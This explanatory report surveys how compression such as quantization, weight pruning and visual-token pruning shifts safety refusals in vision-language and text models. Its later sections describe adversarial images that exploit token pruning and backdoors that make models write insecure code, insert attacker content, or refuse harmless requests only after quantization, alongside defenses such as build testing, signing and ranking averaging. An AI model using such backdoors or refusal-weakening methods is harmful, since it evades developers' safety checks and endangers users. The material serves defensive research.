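Erol's comparison is inconclusive for small devices because the larger model needed more than four times as much memory. It would be fairer to compare SmolVLM2 with a 4-bit model of about two billion parameters, whose weights also take up about 1 GB. Ferdous found the greatest damage to confidence at that size, but none of these studies compares such a model with a half-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, so a developer limited to 1 GB would have to run that test.

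## Does compression change which harmful requests a model refuses?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Compression can make a model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, or refuse harmless ones it used to answer. Most of the evidence comes from text-only models, and researchers can't yet reliably predict how a particular compressed model will behave without testing it.

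### Why refusal might be more fragile than general ability

A model that refuses a request often contains the information needed to answer it. Training only makes it more likely to begin with "Sorry" than with "Sure", and the first few words largely determine the rest. Suppose the uncompressed model scores "Sorry" 0.2 higher than "Sure". If rounding errors from compression lower the score for "Sorry" by 0.15 and raise the score for "Sure" by 0.15, "Sure" comes out ahead and the model writes a fluent answer. A test of general quality would not detect this change.

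*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier findings that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a reply and that a single direction in the model's internal activations largely controls it. A small disturbance along that direction could therefore affect refusal more than a larger one elsewhere.

Some VLMs also seem to refuse by narrow margins. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely LLaVA-v1.6-13B, an older VLM, was to produce a refusal word at each of its layers. For harmful requests, the probability was 0.05% at layer 12 and had reached only 19.6% by layer 37. For harmless requests it stayed below 2.5%, so the model did distinguish between the two. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which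 covers 17 VLMs, shows that a blank image can change whether a model refuses, which also suggests narrow margins.

Refusal does not appear to depend on a few parts of the network that engineers could leave uncompressed. Elluru and colleagues pruned half of the weights in only the 30 components that seemed most involved in refusal, and the model then refused 32.5% of harmful requests. When they instead pruned ten random sets of 30 components, it refused 32.6% on average.

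### What tests of vision-language models show

Elluru and colleagues built VLMSafe-420, a set of 420 harmful inputs, each matched with a similar harmless one. In 226 pairs only the text differs. In 150 pairs the question is neutral and the image differs, and the other 44 have harmful text inside the image. An AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted LLaVA's replies to the harmful inputs into coherent refusals, incoherent output and harmful answers.

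| Build | Coherent refusal | Incoherent output | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 4 bits, NF4 | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |
| 30% of weights pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% of weights pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

The original model already complied with 61% of the harmful requests, so its safeguard was poor even before compression weakened it. The 4-bit build's refusal rate was 5.1 points lower, or about 21 fewer refusals out of 420. Treating the two builds' replies as independent samples gives a 95% interval from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of 1, so the loss at 4 bits is less certain than it looks in the table. Because both builds answered the same questions, comparing their replies pair by pair could narrow that interval.

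Heavy pruning clearly weakened the model's refusals, which fell from 39% to 28% of its coherent replies. The share of harmful answers also fell, from 61.0% to 56.1%, because the model so often produced nonsense. A tester who counted only harmful answers would have wrongly concluded that the model became safer.

LLaVA's low starting point is partly due to the test set. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that nine of ten uncompressed VLMs refused fewer than 26% of harmless questions about harmful images, and VLMSafe-420 has 150 items of roughly this kind. But LLaVA gave about 256 harmful answers, so at least 106 or so must have been to the other 270 items.

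Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time when the request itself was harmful. Such a model has more refusals to lose than LLaVA, but it may also make most of them by a wider margin, which would make them less likely to change under compression. LLaVA's five-point drop is therefore a poor guide to how a newer VLM will behave at 4 bits.

Discarding visual tokens can also weaken refusals, even though the weights stay the same. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with three sets of harmful requests designed to get past the model's safety training. With all its visual tokens, the model complied with 54.0% of the requests on average. Under each of six methods that drop 75% of the tokens, compliance rose to between 59.8% and 63.2%, while scores on ordinary image tasks fell by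 at most 3.4 points. When the same share of tokens was dropped at random, compliance was 52.7%.

The random control suggests which tokens are pruned matters more than how many. Wang and colleagues think pruning methods mostly discard the background, so more of the model's attention goes to whatever is harmful in the foreground. To test this, they varied how sharply one pruned model focused its attention on the image. Compliance rose from 58% to 65% as attention became more concentrated.

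Two related models trained to work with less than 1% of the usual visual tokens complied with harmful requests less often than LLaVA-1.5-7B, at 46.8% and 32.0%. But their training also differed from LLaVA-1.5-7B's, so the small number of tokens may not be the reason.

Published tests of VLMs hardly go beyond this. *LVLM-Compress-Bench* (Kundu, Bhiwandiwalla and colleagues, 2025) measured bias, toxicity and invented objects in compressed LLaVA models, but not refusals. Elluru and colleagues compressed Qwen3-VL-2B, a much newer model, but studied its internal features rather than its refusals. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare the refusals of a current VLM such as Qwen3-VL with those of its quantized builds.

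### Text models that kept their quality scores

Text models have been tested much more than VLMs, and most VLMs contain a text model. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Sahil Kadadekar tested six text models, the largest with about seven billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and format. The formats included a llama.cpp series that goes down to 2 bits, and AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits.

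Nine builds would have passed a quality check because their scores improved or stayed within two points of the original model's, but their refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, including both the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B.

The worst result was for Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its BERTScore, the measure of quality, rose by 8.5. Rounding seldom makes a model better, so the rise may not reflect an improvement. BERTScore measures how closely a reply resembles a reference text, and a change in style can raise it. A team that relied on this score would have approved the build despite the drop in refusals.

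The size of the losses depends on how the tester counts refusals. Kadadekar searched for typical refusal phrases and also had an AI judge read the replies. For one Mistral 7B build, the two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart. According to the judge, the largest change in any GPTQ build was still large, at 51 points rather than 68. A second AI judge relabeled 11,470 replies from across the safety tests, and all nine builds stayed in the same category.

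von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, found much the same with pruning and distillation included. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, the share of general performance that a model kept had almost no correlation with the share of its safety score that it kept (−0.04). The safety score combines resistance to attacks, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless requests.

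Their results also varied by model. Pruning half of the weights with Wanda cut Qwen2.5-7B's safety score to 77% of the original's, while Llama-3.1-8B's stayed at 101%. But pruning also cut Llama's score on grade-school math from 76.8% to 19.5%, and a model that damaged may fail to carry out a harmful request because it can't follow instructions, rather than because it refuses. Three distilled models kept between 72% and 86% of their originals' safety scores.

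### Opposite shifts at 4 bits

Kaya designed an experiment on three text models with three to four billion parameters to find out why such audits disagree. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data they applied to, but recorded them in a private code repository rather than a public registry.

Each model went through a pressure test, which made refusing artificially hard, and an attack test, which used 400 prompts designed to get past refusals. Kaya compared each build's reply with the original model's reply to the same prompt.

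At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful replies in the pressure test rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. On 68 prompts, only the 4-bit version replied harmfully, while on 33 only the original did. But Llama-3.2-3B's compliance in the attack test fell from 45.0% of prompts to 34.8% at 4 bits. Neither model changed significantly in the other test, and the third model, Qwen3-4B, didn't change significantly in either.

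The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is uncertain. It was 6.2 points based on the AI judge's labels, but 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4) based on Kaya's labels for a sample of the replies. Most of this model's replies hit the length limit, and the judge often passed those that had only just begun to comply.

Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build was safer than the original in some respects, but it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests that were worded like attacks, which makes it worse for people who make such requests.

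Kaya then tested whether any change of the same size to the weights would have had these effects. Quantization adds a rounding error to each original weight. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.10 became 0.08, so its error was −0.02. Reversing the error would give a weight of 0.12, and halving it would give 0.09. Kaya built models with the errors reversed, halved or doubled, and others with the errors shuffled or replaced by random noise of the same overall size.

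Six shuffled or random versions of each model moved the results by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, neither clearly different from zero. Reversing the real error reversed the shifts it had caused, to −3.0 points for Qwen and +3.7 for Llama. These reversed shifts are not statistically significant on their own, but each differs clearly from the shift caused by the real error. Behavior changed roughly in proportion to the error across the range from reversed to doubled.

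The specific pattern of rounding errors therefore determined which way each model moved. The evidence is slightly weaker for Llama-3.2-3B, because its three versions with shuffled errors also complied less often, by 4.8 points on average. Part of its shift may come from the sizes of the errors rather than their positions. These shifts were accidental, but an attacker can also prepare a model so that quantizing it triggers harmful behavior.

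A quality check can easily miss a change in how often a model refuses harmful requests. When its rounding error was halved, Llama-3.2-3B complied with attack prompts 5.8 percentage points less often, but its predictions of ordinary text hardly changed.

### Why the number of bits is a poor guide

Kaya also compared quantization formats. The table shows the change from the original model, in percentage points, on the pressure test for Qwen2.5-3B and the attack test for Llama-3.2-3B. MXFP4 is another 4-bit format.

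| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Plain rounding, 4 bits | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | unusable build | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

Three builds of Llama-3.2-3B use exactly 4.50 bits per weight, and their shifts range from −10.3 to +1.0 points. MXFP4 worsened the prediction of ordinary text more than any other usable build in the table, but it barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's behavior in this test.

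This explains much of the disagreement between the audits. Each build has its own rounding errors, so two testers can examine the "same" model at 4 bits and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. For example, when Llama 3.2 3B was compressed with GPTQ, Kadadekar's build refused harmful requests 21 points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with attack prompts 5 points less often. The two testers used different builds and different prompts, so a developer can infer very little about refusals from the label "GPTQ".

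Weak statistics probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that quantized builds of Qwen3-4B refused fewer unsafe requests, but Kaya found no significant shift in a model with the same name. The *Jagged Robustness* results come from 300 samples and have no confidence intervals.

Model size may also matter. In *MOMAT* (2026), quantization changed a 13-billion-parameter text model's compliance by at most two points and degraded smaller models more. Few phones have room for a model that large.

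Both Kadadekar and Kaya found only small changes with Q4_K_M, the llama.cpp format. In Kadadekar's tests, which used an AI judge, refusals changed by at most 2.7 points in any of six models, about the same as at 5 or 8 bits. Q4_K_M's slightly larger size doesn't explain why the changes were small, because another Qwen2.5-3B build, made by plain rounding in smaller groups, shifted 4.1 points toward harmful output at 5.00 bits per weight.

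Q4_K_M is therefore a sensible format to try first, but developers still need to test it. Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after the full set of safety checks. In Kaya's tests, the judge's verdict changed on 15.8% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, although changes in opposite directions nearly canceled out. Neither study included a VLM.

Settings outside the model file can affect refusals just as much. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested text models on 320 harmful requests, with the runtime storing the KV cache at different precisions. Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of the requests with a 16-bit cache, 71.6% at 3 bits and 13.4% at 2 bits. DeepSeek-7B's refusals had already fallen from 51.9% to 32.8% at 3 bits.

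Storing DeepSeek-7B's cache at 4 bits lowered the model's refusal rate by only about two points, but the model answered about 22 requests it had previously refused and refused about 15 it had previously answered. Two phones with identical weight files can therefore refuse different requests if their runtimes store the cache differently.

English-only tests can miss safety losses in other languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested text models on the same harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. After GPTQ quantization, Qwen2.5-7B's share of safe replies stayed at 87% in English but fell from 81% to 74% in Korean and from 81% to 72% in Arabic. Llama-3.1-8B's share fell from 83% to 79% in English and from 32% to 15% in Arabic.

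### Can developers repair the refusals?

The easiest fix is to choose a different build. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly, and Kaya recommends 8 bits wherever memory allows. For a model with two billion parameters, going from 4.5 to 8.5 bits per weight takes another 1 GB of memory. If a device doesn't have that much available, a different 4-bit format may work.

Al Hakim and colleagues tried to protect the weights that matter most for safety and fairness. They scored each weight by its effect on the model's error on safety and fairness examples, minus its effect on the error on general text. The highest-scoring weights stayed at 16 bits, and AWQ rounded the others to 4 bits.

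In the main experiments, this method took more memory than an ordinary 8-bit build, because 60% of the weights stayed at 16 bits and the rest used 4, an average of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. Keeping only 20% at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4, not counting the record of which weights those are. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 20% version gave harmful replies to 4.8% of one set of dangerous requests, compared with 6.0% for ordinary AWQ and 6.1% for the original model. However, its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

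With 60% of its weights protected, Llama-3.1-8B also became far more cautious than the original. Its share of safe replies in Arabic rose from 32% to 89%. That may be welcome, but the method was meant to preserve the model's behavior, and a developer would need to check whether the model now refuses harmless questions in Arabic too.

Retraining needn't make the model larger. *Q-resafe* (2025) describes a method that quantizes a text model and then retrains it on preferred and rejected replies, focusing on safety-critical weights. *Q-realign* (2026) combines the safety repair with quantization. Both methods suit phones better than keeping most weights at 16 bits, although, as with SPEED-Q, the extra training can change other behavior.

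Al Hakim and colleagues compared their way of choosing which weights to protect with the one in *Q-resafe*, but left out the retraining. With 20% of the weights protected, the *Q-resafe* choice led to fewer harmful replies on one test (3.4% against 4.8%) and more on another (9.3% against 6.7%). These results don't show which complete method works better.

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, removed weights instead of protecting them. They deleted weights that contribute much more to a model's unsafe replies than to its safe ones, stopping at about 3% of all weights. On an 8-bit build of Mistral-7B, a text model, unsafe replies fell from 20.7% to 3.8%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 21% to 41%.

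The same method worked somewhat better on a VLM, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. Unsafe replies fell from 17.1% to 2.0%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.0% to 26.3%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped from 7.88 to 6.45, though Si and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as minimal. This VLM was not quantized, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on a quantized one.

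Wang and colleagues developed a repair for visual-token pruning that needs no retraining. It swaps some of the least useful remaining tokens for randomly chosen discarded ones, then moves attention away from tokens that look harmful. With one pruning method, the repair reduced compliance with harmful requests from 62.3% to 50.2%, slightly below the unpruned model's 54.0%. Processing took 57 milliseconds, compared with 56 for pruning alone and 94 without pruning. A separate safety filter gave similar protection but raised the time to 160 milliseconds, slower than the unpruned model. The repair removes the damage from pruning, but this old VLM is still unsafe because it complies with half of the harmful requests.

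If a developer repairs the 16-bit model and then quantizes it, quantization adds new rounding errors, which differ by format. The refusal tests therefore have to use the finished build, with the cache settings it will have on the device. They also have to include both harmful and harmless requests.

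## Can attackers exploit the compression itself?

Attackers can exploit compression by altering an image so that visual-token pruning discards the part that matters, or by publishing a model that misbehaves only after someone quantizes it. They can also copy or replace the model file on an edge device, because the device is in its user's hands.

### Why pruning creates a new weak point

Suppose a pruning rule such as FastV keeps the 115 visual tokens, out of 576, that receive the most attention, and the tokens showing a pedestrian are ranked between 90th and 110th. A slight change to the image that pushes them down 30 places would remove the pedestrian from the model's input. Without pruning, the same change would matter much less, because later layers could still use those tokens.

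Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, tested whether the token ranking is the weak point. They added random noise to images, which hurt pruned models more than unpruned ones. When they made the pruned model process the noisy image using the ranking from the clean one, accuracy returned almost to normal, so the noise had mostly disturbed the tokens' ranking and not their content.

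They also altered images deliberately, with full access to the model and its pruning settings. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumed a weaker attacker, who has the vision encoder but doesn't know the question, the language model or the pruning method. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) began with similar limits but adapted its attack to the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows accuracy on clean and altered images. The first three rows use POPE, the yes/no test about objects in photographs, and the last averages four sets of questions that the model can't answer without the image.

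| Attacker's access | Model | All tokens, clean | All tokens, altered | Pruned, clean | Pruned, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | LLaVA | 97.8% | 92.0% | 88.4% | 36.3% |
| Whole model | Qwen2.5-VL | 95.5% | 87.5% | 82.0% | 6.1% |
| Vision encoder | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.6% | 82.6% | 77.4% | 65.7% |
| Vision encoder, adapted attack | Qwen3.5-9B | 89.6% | 88.9% | 65.1% | 48.5% |

The 6.1% score is oddly low, since guessing would get about half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right. LLaVA's clean score is also 13 points higher in the first row than in the third. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues selected easier questions, most of them about objects that are present in the image. A model that had lost the tokens for the object would then answer "no" and be wrong nearly every time.

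The results in the first two rows also come from fairly heavy changes to the image. Each color value in a pixel runs from 0 to 255, and Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 levels, which people can often see in smooth areas such as sky. Li and colleagues allowed changes of up to only 4 levels, and their attack lowered accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with pruning and 5.4 points without, across three models and three tests.

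To isolate the effect of pruning, Li and colleagues counted the questions that a model got right on the altered image with all its tokens but wrong after pruning. They included only questions that the model had answered correctly on the clean image both with and without pruning. On LLaVA, their attack caused such failures in 20.4% of cases, while the January attack by Zhang and colleagues, rerun with the 4-level limit, caused them in 3.2%. But on Qwen3-VL-8B, the same weakened attack by Zhang and colleagues caused them in 31% to 42% of questions about text in images, depending on the pruning method.

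Pruning itself causes some of the lost accuracy. In the Qwen3.5 experiment, pruning alone lowered accuracy on clean images by 24.5 points, and the attack lowered it by another 16.6. Yan and colleagues had kept only a ninth or an eighteenth of the visual tokens. When they kept a third, the attack lowered accuracy by 8.2 points.

An attacker who only wants wrong answers can get them from an unpruned model. In tests by Li and colleagues, an older attack that ignores pruning made the unpruned LLaVA fail on 46% of the questions it had previously got right, with the same 4-level limit. Pruning adds failures that tests of the unpruned model can't detect. Zhang and colleagues point out that some systems prune more when they are busy. A picture could then cause an error on a phone with several apps open but not in the laboratory, and a developer who tried to reproduce the error might never see it.

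All three attacks alter the image file. An app that reads pictures from messages or websites accepts such files directly. Attacking a device that takes its own photographs is harder, because the alteration would have to survive the lens, the lighting and the viewing angle.

### What helps against these attacks

Keeping more visual tokens reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. Under the attack by Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA's accuracy was 15.9% with a tenth of its visual tokens, 36.3% with a fifth and 60.5% with half. With half its tokens, the model scored 95.2% on clean images.

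A better ranking can recover many of the answers. Li and colleagues took cases where pruning had caused the failure and swapped 7.5% of the individually kept tokens for discarded ones. Random swaps corrected 17.4% of the answers, while swaps chosen using the right answer corrected 42.0%, so the necessary evidence was often still in the image but ranked too low. The right answer isn't available in advance in a real product, but the result suggests that a more stable ranking would help.

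One defense shifts the image by a few pixels to make four versions, ranks the tokens in each and averages the rankings. This helps because tokens that matter tend to rank high in all four versions, while tokens promoted by the attack usually rank high in only one. With one pruning method on LLaVA, the defense cut pruning-specific failures from 18.2% to 3.4% and changed average accuracy on clean images by at most about half a point.

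Li and colleagues then let the attacker take the defense into account, and failures rose to 12.7%. The same attack had a 17.0% failure rate without the defense, so the defense prevented only about a quarter of the failures, down from about four fifths. The defense also runs the vision encoder on four images instead of one, which on a phone could use up much of the time that pruning saves.

Removing suspicious parts of the image is a poor defense. When Zhang and colleagues masked the regions that the model ranked highest, accuracy on altered images rose from 33.7% to 66.9%, but accuracy on clean images with pruning fell from 84.1% to 65.5%. Detectors aren't reliable either. The best of the three that Yan and colleagues tried caught 49.7% of their altered images when set to flag 5% of harmless ones. At that setting, a home camera that analyzed 1,000 harmless images a day would raise about 50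 false alarms.

Developers can also avoid ranking tokens. MiniCPM-V 4.6 merges neighboring patches in a fixed pattern, and Gemma 4 lets the developer choose a smaller number of visual tokens. Neither method has a cutoff that an attacker could push a token below, so this weakness should disappear, although ordinary attacks on images would still work.

### Can pruning make a model safer?

Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*. They argue that visual tokens that fit poorly with the text disturb the language model and weaken its refusals. Their rule for discarding these tokens raised Qwen2.5-VL's average refusal rate from 20.4% to 33.7% on three sets of harmful requests presented through images.

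They also tested it against an attacker who knew the complete rule and altered images to make the model comply. These attacks succeeded 12% to 32% of the time, depending on how much the attacker could change the image, compared with 58% to 66% against the unpruned model. Attacks that did not account for the rule succeeded 4% to 14% of the time.

These results mostly concern a different threat, because Gu and colleagues measured whether a model complies with harmful requests, while the other three teams measured whether it answers ordinary questions correctly. One of their experiments measured both, using CAGE, an attack that targets the tokens most likely to survive pruning. Under this attack, the refusal rate was 29.8% with the new rule and 16.4% without pruning. But accuracy on ordinary questions still fell from 60.5% to 39.7% with the rule, almost the same drop as without pruning (60.3%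 to 39.2%).

The pruning rules are similar in practice. Gu and colleagues identify out-of-place tokens by how little attention they receive from the later part of the question, which is close to what FastV does. The layer where pruning happens matters more than the rule. On one of the three sets, FastV cut refusals from 19% to zero when it pruned in its usual early layer, but raised them to 29.5% when it pruned in the middle of the network. The choice of layer may also help explain why the pruning methods tested by Wang and colleagues weakened refusals.

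Since the rule still ranks tokens, an attacker might be able to mislead it too. Gu and colleagues did not test it against the January attack. Starting the pruning at a later layer would probably not be enough to stop that attack, because a version designed for unknown models still worked when pruning began at the eighth or tenth layer. That version surrounds the picture with a heavily altered border, which a person would notice but an automatic system might not.

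The safety gain depends on which layer drops tokens, and dropping them can make the model worse at reading text. Gu and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each test, which a shipped product cannot do. With one fixed layer, refusals rose from 19.0% to 30.5% on one test set but only from 33.7% to 35.6% on another. Dropping 75% of the tokens in the chosen layer also lowered a text-reading score from 861 to 753 out of 1,000. Dropping 25% left the score at 855 and kept about half of the gain in refusals on the first set, so 25% is a sensible starting point for apps that read documents.

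### Models that misbehave only after quantization

An attacker can also exploit the difference between the version a developer tests and the build that ships. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira and colleagues (2024) prepared one text model that wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision but less than 3% of the time after quantization to 8 bits.

This is possible because rounding discards information. In the earlier example with four weights, every value between about 0.04 and 0.12 becomes the same 4-bit integer. An enormous number of full-precision models therefore round to the same quantized build, and some of them behave very differently from it. An attacker, unlike an honest developer, has a reason to publish one of those.

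The follow-up, *Mind the Gap* (2025), extended the finding to GGUF files. It also showed that the attack works on methods that choose their settings to minimize error, so more careful rounding does not protect against it. *ReQOR* (2026) considers attacked models that insert an attacker's content into replies, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), attacked models refused up to 60.7% of requests after quantization.

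These experiments used text models and image classifiers, but the same risk very likely applies to the language model inside a VLM.

Edge devices are an obvious target. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes the typical victim as someone with limited hardware who downloads a model from a public site and quantizes it. The model is harmless until the victim quantizes it on their own computer, so a site that scans uploads by running them will find nothing.

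Testing the build that will ship is the most useful check. According to *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), this would have exposed the behavior in every experiment it reports. But those researchers knew what to look for. A developer who tests a build with photographs and everyday questions won't notice that it writes insecure code or recommends one brand of hamburger. *ReQOR* more realistically assumes that the defender doesn't know whether a model is compromised or what it might do.

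*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* also suggests quantizing the model with several methods and comparing how the builds behave. Kaya's comparisons showed that untampered builds differ too, so the number of differences is weak evidence of an attack. A pattern in the differences is more suspicious, such as the same product name in many replies or a sudden run of refusals on one subject.

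Some methods try to remove the behavior without knowing what it is. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* reports that two earlier methods worked well on image classifiers at 8 bits but less reliably in some 4-bit settings. Most phones need 4-bit models, and the paper's own method did better at that precision. Any such repair changes the weights, so the developer has to repeat the other tests.

It is easier to prevent the attack than to deal with it later. The attacker must control the original weights, so a developer who gets them from a trusted publisher and quantizes them in-house removes most of the risk. A ready-made build from a stranger needs more caution because its maker could have changed anything. If the maker names the tool, settings and calibration data, the developer can repeat the conversion and compare the files. With the same software version, many tools should produce an identical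 file, so any mismatch needs to be explained.

### When strangers have the device

A cloud provider runs its model on computers it controls, but the owner of a phone or the thief of a home camera can take the device apart and spend months on it. Anyone who extracts the model file can copy it, study it or replace it.

Copying is mainly a concern for companies with private models, since anyone can already download Gemma 4. But everyone who relies on the product's defenses has reason to worry about attackers studying the file, because the attacks on pruning described above require access to the vision encoder or the whole model. Developers should assume that attackers have both, whether from a public download or from a device. Under that assumption, the realistic failure rate for the shifted-image defense is 12.7%, not 3.4%.

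Encrypting the weights protects them in storage. Modern phones already encrypt their storage, which stops a thief who can't unlock the phone but not the phone's owner. An app can add its own encryption, with a key held in a protected part of the chip. But the processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so someone who has taken control of the operating system may be able to copy them from memory.

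App-level encryption can also make the memory problem worse. Google's measure of app memory excludes a weights file mapped directly from storage, but a decrypted copy generally counts as the app's own memory. On an 8 GB phone, that copy alone could push an app with Gemma 4 E2B over the store's threshold.

A digital signature protects users from a model that someone has swapped during a download or update, but it doesn't hide the weights. The developer computes the signature from the model file with a secret key, and the device checks it with a matching public key. Changing a single bit of the file makes the check fail. This protection is lost if an attacker can modify the app and delete the check.

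Secure startup makes that harder. The chip starts with code that nobody can alter and verifies each piece of software before running it, up to the operating system. This protects the model only if the verified software also checks the app and the model file. It can't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in genuine software after the device has started.

The signature has to cover the settings file as well as the weights. Storing the KV cache at very low precision can remove most of a model's refusals, and an attacker could make that change, or raise the pruning rate, by editing one line of an unsigned settings file. The device should also reject older builds, because a build with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

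How much of this is worth doing depends on who could be harmed. A phone owner who removes the refusals from a local model gains little beyond what a public download would provide. Someone who replaces the model in a delivery robot or a car endangers people who never agreed to use it, so those products need the full chain of checks. But a signature only identifies who approved a file. If the developer unknowingly signs a build with quantization-triggered behavior, every device will accept it as genuine.

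## What can go wrong on phones and home devices?

Even a signed, untampered build can fail on a phone. The operating system may close the app to free memory, heat may slow the chip, and the same build may give different answers to the same question on two phones. These faults matter most to people who can't check the answer themselves, such as a blind person asking about a medicine bottle.

### What the makers ship

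Google's built-in model for Android phones is Gemini Nano. 9to5Google (2026) reports that the third version runs on the Pixel 10 and the Galaxy S26. Google built Gemini Nano 4 from Gemma 4, with a fast version based on E2B and a more capable one based on E4B. The Android Developers Blog (2026) said in spring that phones with Gemini Nano 4 would arrive later that year. Gemini Nano already describes unlabeled images in TalkBack, Android's screen reader for blind people. According to Google's *Gemini Nano Multimodal Capabilities on Pixel Phones*, a TalkBack user comes across about 90 such images a day.

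Apple's two on-device models, AFM 3 Core and the larger AFM 3 Core Advanced, both accept images. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists Macs, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, and the iPhone Air as the devices that get the larger model in fall 2026. Apple doesn't give the precision of the new models. AFM 3 Core's 2025 predecessor stored about three billion parameters at 2 bits each (Apple, 2025), which comes to roughly 0.75 GB.

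Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026 for agents that run on a person's own computer. It needs more than the 12 to 16 GB of memory in the current top phones from Apple, Google and Samsung. The sources for the table are Meta's model card on Hugging Face, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, and, for the size of the Gemma file, *Gemma on Android* (Mayol, 2026).

| Model | Parameters | Memory | Published safety measures |
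|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano 4 Fast | 2.3 billion effective in Gemma 4 E2B | about 2.6 GB for the Gemma 4 E2B file | for Gemma 4: tests without filters, advice to app makers to add safeguards |
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | no figure from Apple | safety training in many languages, guardrail models, tests by native speakers |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion in storage, 1 to 4 billion in use | no figure from Apple | the same |
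| Muse Glimmer | 29.6 billion | 19 to 23 GB with image input | safety training, tests of attacks and privacy, advice to confirm irreversible actions |

It is hard to tell from these measures how the build on a given device behaves. Google optimizes Gemma 4 further before it becomes Gemini Nano 4, so test results for one don't establish how safe the other is. Apple reports how often graders preferred its new models' answers but doesn't report refusal or attack rates. Meta reports that its smaller 4-bit build loses 1.0% on average across 15 benchmarks, but it gives only one set of safety scores and doesn't report the 4-bit builds separately.

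### When the phone closes the app or slows it down

An app can check whether a model fits before loading it. On an 8 GB phone, the app that Shekar and colleagues built would not load a model that needed about 2.5 GB, because the app also keeps 0.45 GB free for the system and the phone had only 2.7 to 2.9 GB available with other apps open.

Without such a check, the operating system may kill the app in the middle of a task. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) describes an Android app that uses about 1.9 GB of memory when it reads photographed prescriptions with a two-billion-parameter VLM. Android killed the app three times while it was open on the screen. After Jayaraman reduced its memory use, the app processed 49 photographs without being killed.

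Shekar and colleagues report that an 8 GB Samsung phone never recovered after they ran a seven-billion-parameter text model on it in an early experiment. Its processor and motherboard were damaged. They haven't reproduced the failure, and a single broken phone is weak evidence that the model caused the damage.

A more ordinary problem is that phones slow down as they heat up. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, had two phones write the same long essay 20 times, with one-second pauses between runs, using a 4-bit text model with 1.5 billion parameters. The iPhone 16 Pro slowed from 40.5 to 23.7 tokens per second, which increased the time per essay from 20 seconds to about 35. The Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed by only 15%, from 12.2 to 10.4 tokens per second. But the researchers had turned its screen off and made it read the prompt in small pieces to avoid stronger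 throttling, and it took about 90 seconds to read 258 tokens. The phones also ran different software, so the test doesn't show which handles heat better.

When cool, the iPhone would take 2.0 seconds to generate an 80-token description for a blind pedestrian; when hot, it would take 3.4 seconds. In the extra time, someone walking at 1.4 meters per second covers about two meters.

A home device that runs all day has no idle time to cool down, so heat can slow it. In *Seeing at the Edge (2026)*, a VLM running on the main processor of a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, began to slow after 14 to 17 minutes and lost about 24% of its speed. When the VLM ran on a neural processing unit (NPU) instead, the temperature stayed below 56°C and the speed did not drop.

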